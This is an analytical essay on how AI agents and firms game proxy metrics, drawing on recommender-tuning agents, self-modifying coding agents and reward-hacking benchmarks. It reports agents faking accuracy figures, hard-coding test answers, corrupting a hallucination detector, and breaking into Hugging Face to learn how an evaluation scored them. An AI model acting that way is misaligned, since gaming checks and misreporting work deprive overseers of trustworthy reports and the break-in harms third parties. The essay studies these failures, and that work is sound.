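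The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, training still increased misrepresentation in sales by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, at least in sales. Participants preferred the pitch from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate among simulated buyers. The participants judged descriptions of products they had not bought, so they had little chance to penalize a false claim. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might discourage fabrication.

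The models in this experiment only wrote messages. El and Zou's software ran the contests, picked the winners and did the training, so the optimizer was the training loop. A shop agent with its own panel of simulated buyers could run a similar loop on its own, rewriting whichever pitch had won instead of training a model. El and Zou did not test whether that would produce false claims at similar rates.

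### Agents that tune live recommenders

Several companies let agents do much of the experimental work on their recommender systems. The accounts of this work come from the companies' own engineers, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at YouTube based on Google's Gemini models. One proposes changes to the ranking model, writes the code, and scores the retrained model on past data. The other picks the most promising candidates, tests them on live traffic, collects the results and ends tests that are going badly. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to around 100. Wang and colleagues say that on average the agents' changes did better than 64% of the previous six months' launches on a YouTube-wide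 metric. The individual gains were small, at most 0.08%.

The first agent can also rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from. It queries user logs for patterns, such as whether people spend longer watching videos that others have shared, and edits the reward formula accordingly. It can't compare rewards by how well the model learns them, because a simple reward is easier to learn than a useful one. It therefore uses another proxy, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people go on to watch for a long time. YouTube launched one reward the agent designed, which included a new signal of whether a user was actively engaging with the site. In 2018, Facebook's staff chose the points for comments and likes themselves. An agent at YouTube can now propose the equivalent, although people still choose the business metrics that a launch must improve.

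Some of the limits on the second agent are written instructions to keep certain metrics within bounds. Such instructions are weaker than limits enforced by separate software. In METR's tests, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has given an AI agent more of the judgement. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs a change to shopping recommendations, reads the A/B results and designs the next round. Human experts can block risks to the system, but they don't change the agent's strategies or intervene in its judgements about benefit. The agent scores each variant by adding up the weighted gains in its core metrics and subtracting a penalty if any guardrail metric falls. A harm that doesn't affect either set of metrics has no effect on the score.

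In a live comparison, the agent's fifth version raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% (confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%), while the experts' final version raised it by 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%). The intervals overlap considerably. The agent took eight days and the experts took 14, but the experts completed ten rounds in that time, so the agent was slightly slower per round and finished sooner because it needed fewer rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that all four guardrail metrics improved, but the confidence interval for each includes zero.

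NetEase, a Chinese games company, keeps people in charge of live tests and launches. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) audited 1,586 evaluations that the company's agents completed on past data. When a candidate beat the current model by a set margin in a single run, the system made it the new baseline for later experiments. A feature that could adjust this margin for random variation between runs was turned off.

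Zhang and colleagues call the resulting problem a "KEEP ratchet". Suppose each comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0005 and the threshold is 0.001. If agents try 1,000 changes that have no effect, about 23 will pass. The log will then show a total gain of at least 0.023, although the model is no better. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of NetEase's recorded progress came from random error. They report nine launches with improved metrics in live use, but not how many candidates failed. They expect the ratchet to waste experiments more than to cause bad launches, because engineers still decide which candidates users see.

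| Job | YouTube | Kuaishou | NetEase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose variants | Agent, from a human idea | Agent, from a business request | Agents, within limits set by engineers |
| Build them | Agent | Agent | Agents |
| Measure | Agent collects the metrics | Agent interprets the results | Fixed software, before live tests |
| Decide what to test live | Agent | Agent | Engineers |
| Object | People, at the final review | People, for system-level risks | Agents criticize proposals, and people can refuse a launch |

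A firm can also divide the work more strictly. In *RecSys Factory* (2026), agents act only at set decision points, and their platform receives A/B results as read-only data from each business team's own testing system. But the developers plan a later version of the platform that runs the tests itself.

### An agent that edits its own code

Unlike the recommender agents, which work on a separate model, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that changes itself. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), each version rewrites its own tools and working methods, but the underlying language model stays the same. Software then tests the new version on programming problems, stores it in an archive if it still works, and picks versions from the archive to modify next. After 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

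Much of that improvement was real. The best version from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark the search hadn't used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best version from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

In a preliminary side study, the researchers asked the system to reduce its own hallucinations, including false claims to have used tools. Some versions raised their scores by removing the markers that the detection software looked for. The researchers kept the selection process fixed, so the agent had no control over which versions went forward. But the detector relied on output from code that the agent could edit, which let the agent corrupt the measurement. As one remedy, the researchers propose a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest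 of the system.

Some other designs give the agent more freedom. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

An agent can also investigate how it is scored when nobody has asked it to improve itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

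### How much of AI development agents do

AI developers are combining the same jobs. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only writing code, not choosing what to test or launch.

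People still seem to limit the pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of Claude's code has become the constraint. If writing and reviewing each took half of a project's time, writing the code instantly would only double the speed. Benzinga reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. A company in this position has an obvious reason to let agents review the code too, but that would also make agents responsible for raising objections to it.

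Agents have also worked on making models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. They tried to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

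In the study, 28 experienced researchers also had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not refine their methods through repeated trials before submitting them. The agents' success on the held-out benchmark makes it less likely that they were lucky or had only learned to satisfy the original tests.

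Existing benchmarks could already measure these failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check. A held-out test can't help if nobody knows what it should measure. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the research, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could make a company confident in an unsafe model.

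Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing objections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. That is much more information than most outsiders get, but a review of this kind cannot stop a launch.

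### Is this only a faster product team?

A sceptic might say that an agent running tests is just a product team working faster. Small businesses have always combined the five jobs. A shopkeeper may write her own pages, test them and keep the ones that sell, and she may exaggerate too. Human teams also stop tests early and build on results that were partly due to luck.

The sceptic is mostly right about the recommender agents. YouTube's agents run perhaps ten to a hundred times as many experiments as its engineers did, for about $20,000 in language-model fees over six months. These are differences of degree, but large ones can matter. A manager who can carefully read ten proposals a week can't read a hundred, so she may keep the right to reject proposals but seldom use it.

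Using agents as reviewers also seems to differ only in degree from using people. If three reviewers each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same claim 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model and miss the same claims, all three will miss 20% of false claims. Human colleagues share blind spots too, but rarely to that extent.

Testing is different in kind when the agent running the test is also the system being tested, because the agent can study the test and change its behaviour, which a web page selling kettles can't do. The closest human equivalent is an employee who writes her own appraisal, but she can't make edited copies of herself and keep whichever gets the best appraisal, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

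The shop agent also differs in kind from a frozen chatbot because it does the optimizing itself. When a firm chooses among frozen chatbots, its launch decisions can reflect an incentive that no chatbot is pursuing, and the firm is the one that would change course if the metric changed. By contrast, if customers stopped believing the six-hour claim, the shop agent would drop it the next day without retraining or a decision by the owner. It can do this only because she lets it publish and choose what to test. If she took back both tasks, it would go back to just writing copy quickly.

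## What each kind of case predicts about autonomous agents

An agent like the one in the online shop can do its own optimizing, and people often use the failures of older systems to predict how such agents will behave. A common argument has three steps:

1. Deployed systems have harmed people by maximizing a proxy.
2. People will use proxies to direct much more capable agents too.
3. So capable agents will pursue their proxies in harmful ways.

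The second step is fairly safe, since developers already grade coding agents by automated tests. The first step doesn't specify who did the maximizing, and the implications for agents depend on who it was.

### Recommenders as a warning

The best-known version comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes*, he calls social media algorithms "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with". He writes that they "aren't particularly intelligent" but influence billions of people. He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks learns to change users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are especially predictable. He then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him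 for its podcast and presents YouTube's recommender as his example of an AI that already misbehaves.

Russell places the optimization in the model, which is right only if the algorithm promotes extreme posts because of their later effect on users. But extreme posts may also get clicks on the day they appear, in which case a predictor trained only on the next click would promote them too. Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed a comparison with a world where recommendations leave users' tastes unchanged. This could separate the two explanations, but only in a simulation.

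Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, describe the optimizer more broadly. They call it "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world" and count thousands of engineers, machine learning and a significant fraction of global computing power as part of it, so their optimizer includes both the firm and the model. Elsewhere they add that outsiders, such as intelligence agencies and companies doing SEO, constantly attack recommender systems.

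They also draw a different conclusion from Russell's. They think that making recommenders serve users' values would be good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can. They guess that full success with recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem, though they have little confidence in the figure. How much carries over again depends on who is optimizing. Defences against SEO spam would help protect an agent that outsiders try to manipulate, but would do little to stop an agent from tampering with its own tests.

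The essay originally listed political radicalization and damaged relationships among the side effects of recommenders. In an October 2021 update, Vendrov conceded that the evidence for concrete harms directly due to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but said that the main argument did not strongly depend on them. That is fair, because practice on recommenders could be useful even if they had harmed nobody. Russell's argument does depend on the harms, because it generalizes from them. The evidence has improved a little since then. In the 2023 experiment on X, turning on the ranked feed shifted users' political opinions, but the experiment couldn't show that the ranker promoted posts *because* they shifted opinions.

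### One argument for each optimizer

The argument is easier to test when we specify who is optimizing. The table gives one version each for the model, the firm and outside actors, with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Who found the exploit | What this suggests about agents | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Agents trained in similar ways will learn to game their scores | On tasks that are equally hard for each model, more capable models game at least as often | Gaming gets rarer as models improve, even at equal difficulty |
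| The firm | Released agents will game more than the average candidate | Gaming by the released agent rises with the number of candidates compared on one metric | The best-scoring of 50 candidates games no more often than one picked at random |
| Outside actors | Capable parties that stand to gain will find a metric's weaknesses | Gaming rises with what the gamer stands to gain | Gaming stays the same when the gain changes |

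### Models, training and task difficulty

Failures that a model learned in training are the closest precedent for agents, because developers train agents in much the same way, by rewarding high scores on tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts in multi-step work with files and programs. One task required the agent to build a prediction model in five steps and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and found that the program never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with plausible but made-up accuracy figures.

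The rates at which models exploited the tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mostly on example answers to imitate, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's rate was 0.6%. Thaman points out that the two models differ in everything after the initial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The tests were also small, with 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of tasks per model. Even so, the spread suggests that a failure in one model is a poor guide to how agents trained differently will behave.

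Two studies of coding agents found less reward hacking in more capable models, although such models might be expected to find more exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking became less common as capability rose. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might try sorting and filtering separately, and a hidden test would try both in one query. The study measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

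This gap can reflect poor programming as well as gaming. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that writes sorting and filtering features that don't work together may just be bad at programming. Some of the improvement in stronger models could therefore come from better programming, with no change in their tendency to cheat.

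Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in its coding environment, hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, and only after they could predict what the evaluator would accept. METR counted unusually many cases of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with this finding. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training and prompting and the studies use different tasks.

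Task difficulty may explain much of the conflict. Suppose an agent looks for an exploit only when it can't find an honest solution, and succeeds half the time. A weak model that can solve 40% of the tasks honestly will game 30% of them, while a strong model that can solve 90% will game 5%. If the strong model gets harder tasks and can solve only 40% of them honestly, its rate rises to 30% too, so its lower rate on the original tasks came entirely from its ability to solve them.

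Several results fit this pattern. Thaman found that models that almost never exploited standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In EvilGenie, three commercial coding agents each wrote the expected answers directly into their programs on at most 2.1% of 145 ordinary problems. On nine ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some arguably correct solutions, the agents did so on four, three and two problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

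Properly testing the prediction would require giving stronger models harder tasks, so that each could honestly solve about half of its tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave all the models the same tasks, so the downward trend they found doesn't refute the prediction. Matching difficulty to ability matters in practice because companies will presumably give better agents harder work.

### Firms and the number of candidates

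A firm's choice of which agent to release can make gaming common among released agents even when it is rare among the candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of having learned to game the firm's test, any that have will outscore the rest, and the firm releases the top scorer. The chance that the released agent games the test is 5% if the firm trains one candidate, 40% if it trains 10, 64% if it trains 20 and 92% if it trains 50. Each candidate is equally likely to game the test in every case, but training more of them makes it more likely that at least one does.

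This is why we can't use the firm cases to predict what an agent will try to do. If OpenAI launched an overly flattering chatbot because users preferred it, the launch is evidence about how OpenAI chose among chatbots. A competitor that used the same training but a better launch test might have released a model that flattered people less. But the firm cases are a reason to ask how many candidates a developer compared, and on what measure, before trusting the winner's score.

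SpecBench roughly tests the prediction about numbers. Its agents wrote many versions of each program, and it varied how software picked among them. The simplest method improved one program repeatedly and submitted the last version. A second submitted the version that passed the most visible tests, and a third built new branches from the best-scoring version. If selection on the visible score caused the gaming, the second and third methods should have produced larger gaps than the first.

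More selection can increase gaming, but it doesn't do so consistently. With OpenAI's Codex agent, submitting the best-scoring version gave the largest gap, but branching gave the best hidden-test results. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, branching gave the largest gap. With Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the gap was between 43 and 48 points for every method. Giving agents more steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

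These versions were successive drafts by one agent. A developer that chooses among separately trained agents could test the prediction more directly by measuring gaming in the candidates it rejected as well as in the winner. If it trains its next generation of agents on the winner's work, it could also check whether the winner's gaming spreads to all of them. If it does, it would make sense to treat the problem as one of training.

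### Outsiders and what they stand to gain

Search marketers and publishers find a metric's weaknesses because a better score is worth something to them. In the earlier front-page example, owners would buy up to 6 points instead of 3 if the value of a listing doubled to $12. A search engine could test this by checking whether product categories with higher commissions attract more spam. If they didn't, marketers would seem to be responding to something other than the reward.

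An agent earns no commission, so the history of SEO applies to it only if something else gives it a comparable incentive. The simplest case is an agent that works for a marketer. The agent can test more pages and find more weaknesses than she could, but the motive is still hers, so the prediction about commissions should still hold.

An agent that behaves as though it valued its own score is a harder case. A tester could run the same agent on the same task many times and tell it in half the runs that nobody will use the score. If the agent responds to stakes as a marketer does, it should game the metric less in those runs, whereas a trained habit would probably persist. But the agent might not believe the tester, so an unchanged rate of gaming would be weaker evidence of a habit than a fall would be of a response to stakes.

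The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation scored them went to more trouble than an ordinary shortcut requires. This fits an agent that pursues a high score, but it also fits one that has learned to gather every available fact about a task. An agent's own explanations don't settle which goal it has learned either. In Thaman's tests, models wrote an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits and often treated the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In the R1-Zero run that handed in an empty file, the model described itself as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A model may be confused about what it is doing in a way that a marketer who buys fake reviews is unlikely to be.

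### Does it matter who is optimizing?

The mathematical results on Goodhart's law apply to any selection process, whoever runs it. For autonomous agents too, then, it might not matter whether the model, the firm or outside actors are optimizing, since equally strong optimization of an equally flawed metric would do equal damage.

That is true if nothing about the situation changes. But people use past failures to make predictions about new situations, where some of the parties may be missing. Suppose a hospital lets a single agent schedule its operations and scores the agent by average waiting time. No outsider can see the score or profit from it, and the hospital isn't comparing agents. If past failures of similar metrics came mostly from outsiders, they give the hospital little reason to worry. If those failures came mostly from models, the hospital should check whether the agent is shortening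 the average by leaving difficult patients off the list.

Where the optimization happens also matters because people and models may differ in motive and restraint. A person who games a metric usually wants money, votes or attention, but may hold back out of conscience or fear of the law. A model doesn't need money, which should make gaming less likely, but it also has no career to lose, which removes a reason to hold back. METR's paid programmers rarely cheated in the way the models it tested did, so the lack of restraint seemed to matter more than the lack of financial motive, at least in that setting.

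*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* suggests that instruction-following training also strengthens a model's ability to predict the evaluator, while safety training partly keeps the model from acting on those predictions. A model trained in both ways could detect an exploit without using it, much as a product team may decide against alarming notifications. But Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest that this restraint can weaken when honest work stops succeeding.

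Thaman also found that the models differed from determined human gamers. Closing the loopholes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a folder not mentioned in the instructions. Once Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the work honestly. A marketer who loses one trick will generally look for another, because she still wants the ranking. On these tasks, the models seem mostly to have taken easy opportunities. But they were older models working for at most 15 minutes per task, and the Hugging Face agents were much more persistent.

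### Will firms correct their metrics?

Firms do fix bad metrics. Facebook eventually gave the "angry" reaction no weight, YouTube stopped relying on views, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days. A history of famous failures leaves out the metrics that staff corrected before outsiders noticed, so it probably exaggerates how often a proxy leads to lasting harm.

It also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. OpenAI acted quickly because users could see the flattery, but Facebook took three years to remove the weight from angry reactions. An agent that games its tests may be more like the Facebook case. In SpecBench, programs got near-perfect results on the visible tests however badly they did on the hidden ones, so a company that looked only at the visible tests would have seen nothing to correct.

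Vendrov and Nixon offer an economic reason for slow correction. They argue that companies underinvest in serving users' values because the research is difficult and much of the benefit would go to others. They also argue that companies will quickly adopt better methods once someone shows they are practical and profitable. They estimate a 30% or so chance that this picture is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines their analysis.

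Hidden tests can make a firm much less likely to release a gamer. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, suppose the firm throws out any candidate that fails a hidden test, and the test catches nine out of ten gamers. The chance that the firm releases a gamer falls from 64% to just under 10%. The test will catch fewer gamers if the firm keeps revising its agents to pass it.

Past corrections may also make people too confident. Vendrov and Nixon worry that success in aligning recommenders could persuade the public to trust AI systems in general, even if the methods stop working on more capable ones. A firm that has fixed several ranking formulas has learned to deal with software that can't look for the next loophole, which is a different problem from dealing with an agent that can.

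### Do organizations stay in control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the last step of the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that people and organizations will keep control of advanced AI, partly because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be worth using. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down at once. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. They also predict that agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations.

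This is a good reply to the idea that an agent with an obviously absurd goal will end up running something important, since a robot that steals paperclips fails its early tests immediately. It works less well for metric gaming, because the tests that are supposed to stop a bad agent are proxies too. A coding agent that stores the expected answers passes them and may be given a more important job as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider systems that only appear to behave well in tests. They call this an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. How well those methods will work against a particular agent has to be tested.

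Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unsafe self-driving cars hurt the companies that make them, because it is usually clear which car crashed. They say social media companies felt less pressure to make their ranking algorithms safe, partly because harm is extremely hard to trace to them and the research remains contested. They expect some future uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media. Metric gaming by agents could resemble the social media case whenever a company can't tell whether the agent, the company's choice of agent or an outsider caused the failure.

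By September 2026 they had changed their minds on some points. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written after the break-in at Hugging Face, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. But they think the incidents support their view that warning signs will appear early, because the agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They add that known control methods would have prevented the break-in.

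If they are right, the incident shows that an organization can have the means to control its agents and fail to use them. Their original argument relied on market forces to make companies careful, but OpenAI's commercial interest in avoiding such an embarrassment was evidently not enough. They now favour making AI companies liable for what their agents do, and more investment in methods of control. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give firms and regulators more time to learn from small failures. That extra time would help less with agents inside AI companies, because those companies can start using a new model before anyone else has it.

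*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that human control is a matter of degree, and that people can lose it even if no AI gains it. The owner of the online shop could always switch her agent off. But if she has stopped reading its pages and looks only at sales, she won't know she has a reason to until customers start returning the kettles.
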